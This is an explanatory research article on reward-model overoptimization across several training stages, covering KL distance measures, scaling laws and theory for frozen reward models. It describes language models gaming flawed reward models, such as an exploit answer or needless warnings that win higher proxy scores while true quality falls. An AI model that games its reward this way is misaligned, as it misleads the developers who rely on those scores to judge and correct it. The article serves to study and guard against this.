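# Reward-model overoptimization over many training stages: does total distance or per-stage pressure do the damage?

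## The question, and three ways to measure how far training has moved a model

Reward-model overoptimization happens when developers train a language model so hard against an imperfect automatic score that its answers get worse. The score comes from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model stands in for human judgements, which cost too much to collect for every answer. As training raises the score, the answers improve at first, then get worse while the score keeps climbing. In controlled experiments, the decline begins once the language model has moved some distance from where it started. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, connects this pattern with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people make it a target.

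Most measurements of overoptimization come from one run of training against one reward model. But language models go through several stages: pretraining on raw text, often mid-training on more selective data, then supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning. A reward for safe behaviour usually enters late, and Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Mid-Training* that most safety training still follows pretraining. However, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, use a judge model that rewards safe text during pretraining, and Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, treat the time at which safety interventions start as a design choice. A developer can therefore apply a safety reward model once, near the end, or keep using it through many stages.

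Two hypotheses differ on whether the longer exposure is itself harmful. Under the running-total hypothesis, optimization against the same flaws adds up across stages. Ten mild stages then amount to one severe stage, and a developer who keeps each stage within a limit that is safe for a single run will still pass the turning point at some stage. Under the per-stage hypothesis, harm depends only on how strongly each stage optimizes, so a limit that works for one stage works for all ten, however far the model ends up from where it started.

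This argument depends largely on the flaws being the same from stage to stage. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) sets out a protocol for checking automatic safety judges before and during their use as training rewards. It observes that a judge that errs in only one direction gives the policy a single region to exploit. Suppose a judge rates any answer that opens with a warning as safe, whatever follows. An early stage of training with this judge makes such openings more common. If training uses the same judge again three stages later, it can make them more common still, unless something in between has corrected the judge or the model.

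### Policies, reward models and the KL penalty

In this literature, a policy is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Training changes those probabilities.

To build a reward model, developers draw pairs of answers from an initial policy, ask people to pick the better one, and fit a network that gives each answer a score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lays out the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means that people choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the gap between scores, so the zero point of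 the scale is arbitrary.

Distance is relevant because the reward model's training pairs come from the initial policy, so they contain little besides that policy's kind of answer. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) points out that as training shifts the policy, the reward model has to score answers unlike those in its training data, and its scores on those answers haven't been checked.

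To measure the damage, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model in place of human judges. This model labels the pairs, and its own score, called the gold reward, is treated as the truth. Training maximises the proxy reward, which is the score from a separate and usually smaller reward model.

In reinforcement learning the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. If developers maximised the score alone, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, the policy might exploit the reward model's errors. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

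expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is often the model right after supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Common implementations give the reward once, at the end of the answer, but apply the penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word).

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β tilts the policy more strongly towards high scores, so 1/β is a natural measure of the pressure in a stage. But doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so pressures from two stages are comparable only if their reward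 models share a scale.

### KL divergence with two answers

The KL divergence of a policy P from a starting policy Q is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over answers y drawn from P. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

Take a prompt with two possible answers, one cautious and one direct, and a starting policy that gives each with probability 0.5. Training raises the cautious answer to 0.9. The divergence of the trained policy from the starting one is

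0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

The same formula gives 0.51 nats for the reverse change, from a 0.9/0.1 policy back to 0.5/0.5. The measure is not symmetric, so reversing a change can give a larger value than the original change did.

For small shifts, KL is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. Raising the cautious answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.55 gives a KL of about 0.005 nats, and a shift twice as large, to 0.6, gives about 0.020, four times as much. Gao and colleagues therefore use d = √KL, which grows roughly in proportion to the shift. For the shift from 0.5 to 0.9, d ≈ 0.61.

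Best-of-n sampling raises the reward-model score without training. It draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This defines a new policy in which high-scoring answers are more likely, and a larger n moves that policy further from the reference. Researchers commonly compute its divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, as Gao and colleagues did, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most make the better answer certain, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives about 3.6 at n = 100. The two agree closely when each answer is so improbable that n draws rarely contain a repeat.

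KL has a more basic weakness as a measure of optimization, which is that it includes every change in the answers, even those unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues note that some changes increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a very small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially. They advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between different methods. Using it to compare the supervised and reinforcement learning stages of a training pipeline would be a comparison of this kind.

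### Endpoint distance, summed stage distance and total pressure

A single training stage has one starting policy, one final policy and one value of β, but with several stages there are at least three ways to measure how far training has moved the model. Endpoint distance is d from the first policy to the last, whatever happened in between. Summed stage distance is the sum of each stage's d, measured from the policy that stage started with. Total pressure is the sum of 1/β over the stages, regardless of where the policy went.

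The two-answer model shows how the measures can differ. If the reward model scores the cautious answer one point above the direct one and β is about 0.455, the pressure is 2.2. The exponential factor is then 9, which turns even odds into nine to one and gives the 0.9/0.1 policy above. Another stage of equal pressure follows, with the penalty measured from the 0.9/0.1 policy. If the reward is the same, the odds rise from 9 to 81 and the cautious answer's probability reaches 0.988. If the new reward has the opposite preference, the odds fall from 9 to 1 and the model returns to its starting policy.

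| Training | Final probability of the cautious answer | Endpoint distance | Summed stage distance | Total pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 2.2 |
| Two stages, same reward | 0.988 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 4.4 |
| Two stages, opposite rewards | 0.50 | 0 | 1.32 | 4.4 |

The two-stage cases have the same total pressure, but one model ends well away from the start while the other returns to it, giving an endpoint distance of zero. The model that returns has the largest summed stage distance of the three. Pressure is 2.2 in every stage, so the per-stage hypothesis predicts the same risk in all three cases. The running-total hypothesis predicts different risks, but the ranking depends on which total one uses. A developer who monitors only endpoint distance would detect no change in the last case, even though both stages applied strong pressure.

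The KL divergences of separate stages do not generally add up to the divergence from first policy to last. In the same-reward case, the stages measure 0.37 and 0.07 nats, a total of 0.43 (the parts are rounded), while the divergence from first policy to last is 0.63. A developer who adds the stages' KL readings can therefore underestimate how far the model has moved. Adding the square roots overestimates the distance here, giving 0.86 instead of 0.79, but it need not do so in general. When Gao and colleagues extended their single-run findings to repeated rounds of training, they assumed that d is additive across rounds, which they called a simplifying assumption that needed further research. It is a fair approximation when stages keep pushing in one direction, but a poor one when they reverse each other.

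Total pressure has a firmer mathematical basis, but only under narrow conditions. The conditions are that the reward model never changes, the reference policy is reset to the current policy before each stage, and each stage is trained to its optimum. The stages' exponential factors then multiply, so their exponents add. Ackermann and colleagues use this to show that k stages at a given β have the same optimal policy as one stage at β/k. Real training may not reach the optimum, in which case total pressure describes the training settings better than it describes the model.

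### The facts that decide between the hypotheses

Much depends on whether the reward model stays frozen or developers refresh it. A frozen reward model carries the same errors into every stage, so each stage can build on the previous stage's exploitation of them. Developers refresh a reward model by collecting new judgements on the current policy's answers and retraining it, so that its data covers those answers again. This may remove the old errors, but it may also introduce new ones. Refreshing can also be partial. Wolf and colleagues distinguish pipelines that train each new reward model only on the latest judgements from pipelines that pool the judgements of all rounds. A developer can also average the new reward model with its predecessors, which keeps some of the old errors. Collecting new judgements costs money, and Ackermann and colleagues describe the KL penalty as the cheaper alternative.

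The reference policy determines what the penalty can restrain. If it stays fixed at the very first policy, a second stage with the same reward model and the same β has the same optimum as the first. A model that has already reached 0.9/0.1 therefore stays there, even though the total pressure has nominally doubled. If the reference instead resets to the current policy at the start of each stage, the penalty falls back to zero each time, and the model can drift a long way in steps that each look small by the objective's only measure of distance. Pipelines often move the reference without anyone having decided to. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) describe a typical chain in which a reference model becomes a safety-trained policy, which then becomes the starting point for fine-tuning on another task. They measure how far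 the safety-trained policy departs from the reference model, and how far the fine-tuned policy departs from the safety-trained one. Even a run with a fixed reference has a moving element if it uses PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, because PPO also limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy.

The model a stage starts from can differ from the model its penalty is anchored to. Wolf and colleagues consider pipelines that return to the supervised fine-tuned model before every round, pipelines that continue from the latest policy, and blends of the two. Returning to the supervised fine-tuned model discards the movement of earlier rounds and resets the running total, though what the developers learned may survive in the retrained reward model.

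Later stages can also preserve or erase the changes that earlier ones made. The running-total hypothesis depends on those changes being preserved. If ordinary training between two safety stages erases the changes from the first, the second has little to add to. Sabbaghi and colleagues worry about losing good behaviour, since fine-tuning for one purpose can unintentionally undo safety training. The same process might remove bad behaviour learned from a flawed reward model, but there is no reason to expect good and bad behaviour to fade at the same rate. Wolf and colleagues have the opposite worry about continuing from the latest policy, that undesirable behaviour from an early round may prove impossible to unlearn.

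None of the three measures is enough to settle this alone, partly because researchers usually average KL over a set of prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues limit the average in their own method because this lets a policy change a great deal on a new task's prompts while staying close overall. A stage of mathematics training could therefore raise the average considerably without changing the answers to dangerous questions, or change those answers a lot while barely raising the average.

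## What single training runs show about distance and true reward

The evidence that damage grows with distance starts with Gao and colleagues, who plotted gold reward against distance from the starting policy. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project.

The starting policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers. A policy wrote 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They used PPO or best-of-n to optimize a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time. They scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model, shifting the scores so that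 the starting policy averaged zero. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

One prompt in their appendix is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The pothole answer's gold score is higher than the correct answer's, so the gold reward is the true reward only because the experiment defines it that way. Scores on a single prompt jump around like this, but averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rises smoothly to a peak and then falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing.

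### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula to each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the distance √KL. The coefficients α and β differ across methods and reward models. This β is unrelated to the β that weights the KL penalty in the training objective.

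Gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The formulas also give the gold reward at the peak and the distance at which the whole gain is lost.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
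| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 2 × peak distance | about 2.7 × peak distance |

The reinforcement-learning peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small errors in either coefficient can move it a lot. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, or a KL of 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 moves it to d ≈ 4.5, or 20 nats. Developers therefore need a very good fit to derive a KL limit from the fitted coefficients.

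Neither formula covers a second stage of training. Under the running-total hypothesis, the second stage continues along the old curve from the distance already reached, where the slope of true reward may be close to zero or negative. Under the per-stage hypothesis, each stage starts a new curve, so the second stage begins with steep gains again. Gao and colleagues assumed a new curve for rounds with a retrained reward model, but their single runs can't test that assumption.

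The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new results matched the formula's prediction, but the experiment extended the range of d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The test of the reinforcement-learning formula was weaker, because the researchers fitted it to the low-KL part of existing runs and checked it against the rest of the same runs. This formula also can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. A pipeline of many very short stages would repeatedly return to the part of the curve where the formula is least reliable.

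### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models could be optimized further before true reward began to fall. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with reward-model size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all sizes and vary only β. As the reward model grew, β fell, so true reward peaked at a greater distance and a higher value.

More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. To check whether those models had simply had too few training steps, the researchers tried four passes over 2,000 comparisons. This brought the loss to only 0.684, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons brought it to 0.655, which shows that the models needed new comparisons more than repeated training on the old ones.

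A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same for both. If this held generally, a developer could find the safe distance on a small policy and apply it to a large one. But the comparison involved only two policy sizes, and later experiments with other methods found differences between models.

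Gao and colleagues also offered an explanation of the two coefficients. Suppose the proxy reward is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise. If noise and quality vary equally, every two points of proxy reward bring one point of true quality. They link this loss to α. It is a constant share of the gain, so it can't make the gold reward fall. They expect the fall to come mostly from the reward model's errors on answers unlike its training data, which they link to β. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length and goes on favouring it in answers far longer than any it was trained on.

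On this reading, the noise removes the same share of the proxy gain however far the policy has moved, while errors on unfamiliar answers get worse as it moves further. Only those errors are a reason to track total distance across stages.

### Why a KL reading means different things for different methods

Reinforcement learning uses about ten times as much KL as best-of-n for a similar effect, according to Lambert in *Lecture 9* of his course. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the starting policy already produces, and its KL grows roughly with ln n, so doubling n adds at most about 0.7 nats. PPO changes the policy a little at each step and starts the next step from the changed policy. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

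The same KL distance can therefore be past the peak for best-of-n and well before it for PPO. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, but PPO still needed more proxy reward at first to reach the same gold reward, and it peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

The researchers warn that KL counts movement irrelevant to the reward and can miss small changes that matter. Suppose a policy begins half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training makes it always begin with "Sure". The KL is 0.69 nats, though the answers are no better or worse. Now suppose a policy gives dangerous instructions in one answer out of 1,000, and training raises this to one in 100. The KL from this tenfold rise is only 0.014 nats, about a fiftieth of the KL from the change of greeting. A KL limit on a safety stage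 therefore gives weak protection against rare failures, and adding up the KL from several stages wouldn't make it stronger.

### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Every run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping it early.

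This is the most direct single-run evidence on pressure and distance. Within one stage, pressure affected the gold reward only through the distance it produced. The runs without a penalty also support this. Their pressure, 1/β, was always infinite, yet the damage ranged from none to severe depending on how far the policy had moved. But each run had one starting policy and one frozen reward model, so endpoint distance and distance travelled within the stage were the same. The result therefore favours distance over pressure but doesn't show which of the two distances to count in a pipeline with many stages.

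The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a similar gain in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on mathematics problems, which reached the same training reward at lower KL under a stronger penalty. The reward there depended on whether the model's answer matched the known solution. More reward per nat is useful when the reward closely measures what one wants, but Gao and colleagues' result suggests that it may be useless when the reward is a flawed proxy.

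Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), instead holds that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, which would mean that the penalty does shift the curve of gold reward against KL. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they had mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to curb overoptimization better than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they couldn't explain. Resetting the reference policy may matter too, since Ackermann and colleagues found that the number of steps between resets changed the gold reward at a given KL.

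### A ceiling set by the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model of the problem. In their model each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the final policy may have a KL of at most K from the starting policy, which chooses without regard to reward. The average gain in true reward then obeys

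gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives two separate limits, one from K and one from M, and the lower of them applies.

The limit that K places on the gain in true reward follows from a standard inequality between KL and averages. If x is the true reward of the chosen answer minus the mean, then for any positive t, the final policy's average of t·x is at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of exp(t·x). Because the starting policy's choices are unrelated to the rewards, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). In terms of the distance d = √K, the bound is √2·σ·d, which is linear in d. This is why the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves looks roughly like √KL.

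M limits the expected reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the mean. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best compared answer, and the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

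If M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, then 2pM = 6,000 and ln(6,001) ≈ 8.7. A policy with a budget of 4 nats can gain at most √8 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations. The ceiling rises to 4.2 at 8.7 nats, and a larger budget doesn't raise it further. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only 12%, to 4.7. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy can come within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when the budget and the data are both large.

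#### How well the experiments fit

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on datasets of 600 or more comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached.

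With noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in those peaks. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained about 95 to 96%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. Plain ln M was harder to rule out. For the smallest proxy without noise, it explained 99.0%, against 99.2% for the predicted form, and with noise it did slightly better. The tests clearly favoured √(ln M) only for the two larger proxies without noise. The experiment's firmest finding is that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns.

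The fits also leave a and b free, so they test the shape of the law but not the height of the ceiling. The researchers did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n and also reweighted the sampled answers by an exponential of the proxy reward, which approximates the ideal outcome of training with a KL penalty. The law still needs to be tested on trained policies because PPO and best-of-n use KL so differently.

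#### What the ceiling implies for several stages

In the bound, K is the divergence of the final policy from the starting policy, and the proof doesn't depend on the path between them. Neither summed stage distance nor total pressure appears in the bound. Ten stages with one frozen reward model therefore have the same upper bound as a single stage that ends at the same policy, as long as no stage adds new preference data.

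But the inequality only limits how much the gold reward can gain. Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), the gold reward could stay level or collapse without violating it. The proof includes a proxy that never causes a fall, which scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparison data. Under the model's assumptions, any policy's average proxy reward then equals its average gold reward, so harder optimization can't raise one and lower the other. Limited data alone therefore explains why gains run out, but explaining a decline also requires a reward model with errors that optimization can exploit.

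Theories that include such errors do produce a peak. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softened best-of-n in which the developer can adjust how strongly selection favours high scores. Stronger selection allows a larger gain but increases the harm from the proxy's errors, so for a given n an intermediate strength is best. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a proof that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n.

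The bound also assumes that the choice of which answers to compare doesn't depend on their rewards. That fits a dataset collected once from the starting policy. When developers refresh a reward model, they draw new pairs from a policy that earlier rewards have already shaped, so answers with high rewards are more likely to enter the comparisons. The counting step then no longer applies, because it treats the compared answers as ordinary draws from the reward distribution. The true ceiling might be similar or higher, and Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work. Their result therefore applies much more to repeated use of a frozen reward model than to pipelines that relabel between stages.

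### Direct preference training

Some methods train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference policy. In 2024 it wasn't obvious that such methods would overoptimize, since no learned model scores the policy's outputs during training.

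Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. The models' win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Under weak penalties, most runs did best within the first quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model reached much higher KL under the same settings and deteriorated almost at once. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size, because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy is also a weaker reward model.

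Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall of true reward is better established than the exact curve. *RePO* (2025), whose method has no reference policy, replaced KL in the formula with the average margin between preferred and rejected answers.

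### Replications and exceptions since 2025

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced the basic result with newer models and found a way to move the policy further from its starting point without overoptimizing. Their gold model had 8 billion parameters, and their proxies had 774 million to 2.7 billion. Ordinary PPO overoptimized, and most of the usual remedies, including a KL penalty and groups of four reward models, didn't fully prevent it.

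Their own method estimates which tokens could plausibly come next in the reward model's training data and assigns the lowest possible value to any other token. With this method, proxy and gold reward rose together throughout training, and gold reward kept rising past the KL distances at which it had begun to fall in runs with a KL penalty. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two answers was better 75.9% of the time when the answers contained only plausible tokens, and 58.1% of the time, not far above chance, when they contained other tokens.

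This is good evidence that distance from the starting policy is partly a proxy for distance from the data the reward model learned from. The two distances usually grow together, but not always. A policy could therefore move a long way over several stages and stay where the reward model is reliable, or leave that region in one short stage. The evidence is limited because the researchers were testing their own method and again used a gold model in place of people. They also note that the method may not carry over to prompts unlike those in the reward model's data.

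A safe distance for one model may also be unsafe for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models of three sizes to write summaries, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. At 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, KL grew steadily without immediate collapse. At 2.8 billion, the model overoptimized severely at similar KL. Each configuration ran only once, so chance may explain some of the difference, especially since it would be odd for the middle size to be the most fragile.

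The same experiments offer a rough small-scale parallel to the dispute over stages, because Çağatan and Akgün also measured the KL between successive policies within a run. With a KL penalty, these steps stayed small, even in runs that later overoptimized because the penalty was too weak. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus instead, they tried very tight limits on how much a single update could change the policy, but it still drifted and overoptimized. In both cases, small steps still added up to harm. An update is much shorter than a stage, and the reward model was frozen throughout, so the parallel is closest for pipelines that reuse one reward model without resetting the policy.

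These studies all measure overoptimization as a fall in average quality, which can miss the kind of failure that matters most for safety. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robot policies trained on visual rewards and measures outcomes in a simulator, independently of the reward. Task success rose while one kind of failure became more common. Similarly, a language model trained on a safety reward could earn a higher average gold reward while giving harmful answers more often to one type of request. Such a model would still be before the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, so it would not appear overoptimized.

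## What theory says when the same reward model is used at every stage

If the reward model is frozen and every stage trains to its optimum, we can derive the final policy exactly, which answers part of the question that single runs leave open. The result depends mainly on which policy the KL penalty uses as its reference.

### The optimum of one stage and of many

For one prompt, a stage maximises

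Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference policy, and the sums run over all possible answers y. To confirm that the best π is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), write that policy as

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this expression into the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

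β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every π. KL is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match, so the objective has a single maximum, at π = π*.

Now let a second stage use the same reward model, with π* as both its starting policy and its reference policy. Its optimum multiplies π* by another factor of exp(r/β), which makes the exponent 2r/β. After k such stages,

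π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k·r(y)/β).

This confirms the result from Ackermann and colleagues that k stages at β are equivalent to a single stage at β/k. If β differs from stage to stage, the exponent is r times the total pressure, which is the sum of the 1/β values.

A small example shows how this can affect gold reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a plain answer with proxy and gold rewards of 0, a good answer with both rewards at 1, and an exploit with a proxy reward of 1.5 and a gold reward of −1. The starting policy gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, respectively, and every stage uses β = 0.5.

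| Stages completed | Probability of the exploit | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL within the latest stage | KL from the first policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.18 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.08 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.25 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1.37 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 3.27 |

The first stage clearly helps, but the next three apply the same pressure and do damage, which contradicts the per-stage hypothesis. The KL within each stage shrinks as gold reward falls, so a developer who watches only per-stage KL would think training was stabilizing.

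The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any exploit that outscores every good answer. Each stage multiplies the exploit's odds relative to the best good answer by the same factor, here about 2.7, so the exploit eventually becomes more likely than any good answer, however rare it was at first. If the highest-scoring answer is a good one, the model converges on that answer instead. Pressure therefore accumulates across stages, but whether it does harm depends on which answers the reward model scores highest.

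### Fixed reference, moving reference and no penalty

If the reference policy is always the initial policy, every stage has the same optimum. The model in the example reaches a gold reward of 0.50 after one stage and stays there for the next three stages and any that follow.

A fixed reference also guarantees a limit on KL, even if training hasn't converged. Any policy that does at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective must have gained at least β × KL in proxy reward. If the reward model's scores span a range R, such a policy's KL from the first policy is at most R/β after any number of stages. In the example, that limit is 3 nats. With a moving reference, the same argument limits only the KL within each stage.

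The reference model usually changes from one stage to the next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the model from the previous training stage, and calls a KL penalty towards it the most popular form of regularization as of 2026. A developer who uses this penalty with a frozen reward model therefore adds optimization pressure at every stage.

Without a KL penalty, the only optimal policy gives all the probability to the highest-scoring answer, so the outcome depends on how far training gets before it stops. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalised PPO runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, which suggests that ten equal stages would increase d about ten times as much as one. Dividing a fixed number of steps into stages makes no difference here, apart from side effects such as restarting the learning-rate schedule.

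This case is closely related to the moving reference. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies the one-stage formula to a single training update, with the current policy as the reference. In that idealised picture, training with no penalty towards an older policy is a very long chain of tiny stages, with the reference reset after each.

#### A model with an unreliable checker

Rad and colleagues worked out the three cases for a checker that marks each answer right or wrong and is sometimes wrong itself. They measure the checker's quality by J, the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. A perfect checker has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a checker with negative J accepts a larger share of bad answers than of good ones.

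Without a KL penalty, the probability of a bad answer falls towards zero if J is positive and rises towards one if J is negative. With a penalty towards a fixed reference, the probability converges to a single value between zero and one. If J is negative, that value is higher than the reference policy's rate of bad answers. If developers then reset the reference to the new policy, the next stage converges to a higher value still, and with repeated resets the probability keeps rising towards one. A fixed reference therefore limits the harm from a misleading checker, and repeated resets remove that limit.

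They tested the unpenalised case on Python programming problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, flipping the results of a real checker at random. The model initially solved about 13% of the validation problems on its first attempt. After 1,410 updates, it solved 20.8% with the accurate checker and 13.4% with a checker that accepted half of all answers, good or bad. With a checker that slightly favoured bad answers, accepting 60% of them and 50% of good ones, it solved only 0.16%.

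In this model, repetition is harmless when J is positive, because errors slow learning without changing where it ends up. But the errors in the experiment were random, and a safety judge's errors are more likely to be systematic. The judge could have a positive J on most requests and a negative J on one type, for example if it accepted harmful answers written in a clinical tone and rejected blunt refusals. Since the equations apply to each prompt separately, repeated training would improve the model on most requests and make it worse on that type.

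### A safety reward alongside changing capability rewards

Pipelines rarely repeat exactly the same objective. A more realistic stage combines a capability reward c, such as success at mathematics or coding, with a safety reward s that has weight w. If the safety reward model stays frozen while the capability reward changes, the moving-reference optimum after k stages is

π_k ∝ π₀ exp(c₁/β₁ + … + c_k/β_k + s·(w₁/β₁ + … + w_k/β_k)).

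The safety terms add up across stages even though each stage has a different total reward. Ten stages that each give safety a tenth of its usual weight put as much pressure on the safety reward model as one stage at full weight with the same β.

Suppose the safety reward model wrongly gives 0.2 extra points to answers that open with a warning. With w = 0.5 and β = 0.1, each stage adds 1 to the exponent. Between two otherwise equal answers, the odds of the one with the warning rise by a factor of 2.7 in one stage and about 22,000 in ten. A capability reward that penalises needless warnings by more than 0.1 points would reverse the trend, but directly only on prompts in its own stage. A coding stage may include few of the prompts on which the safety reward model errs.

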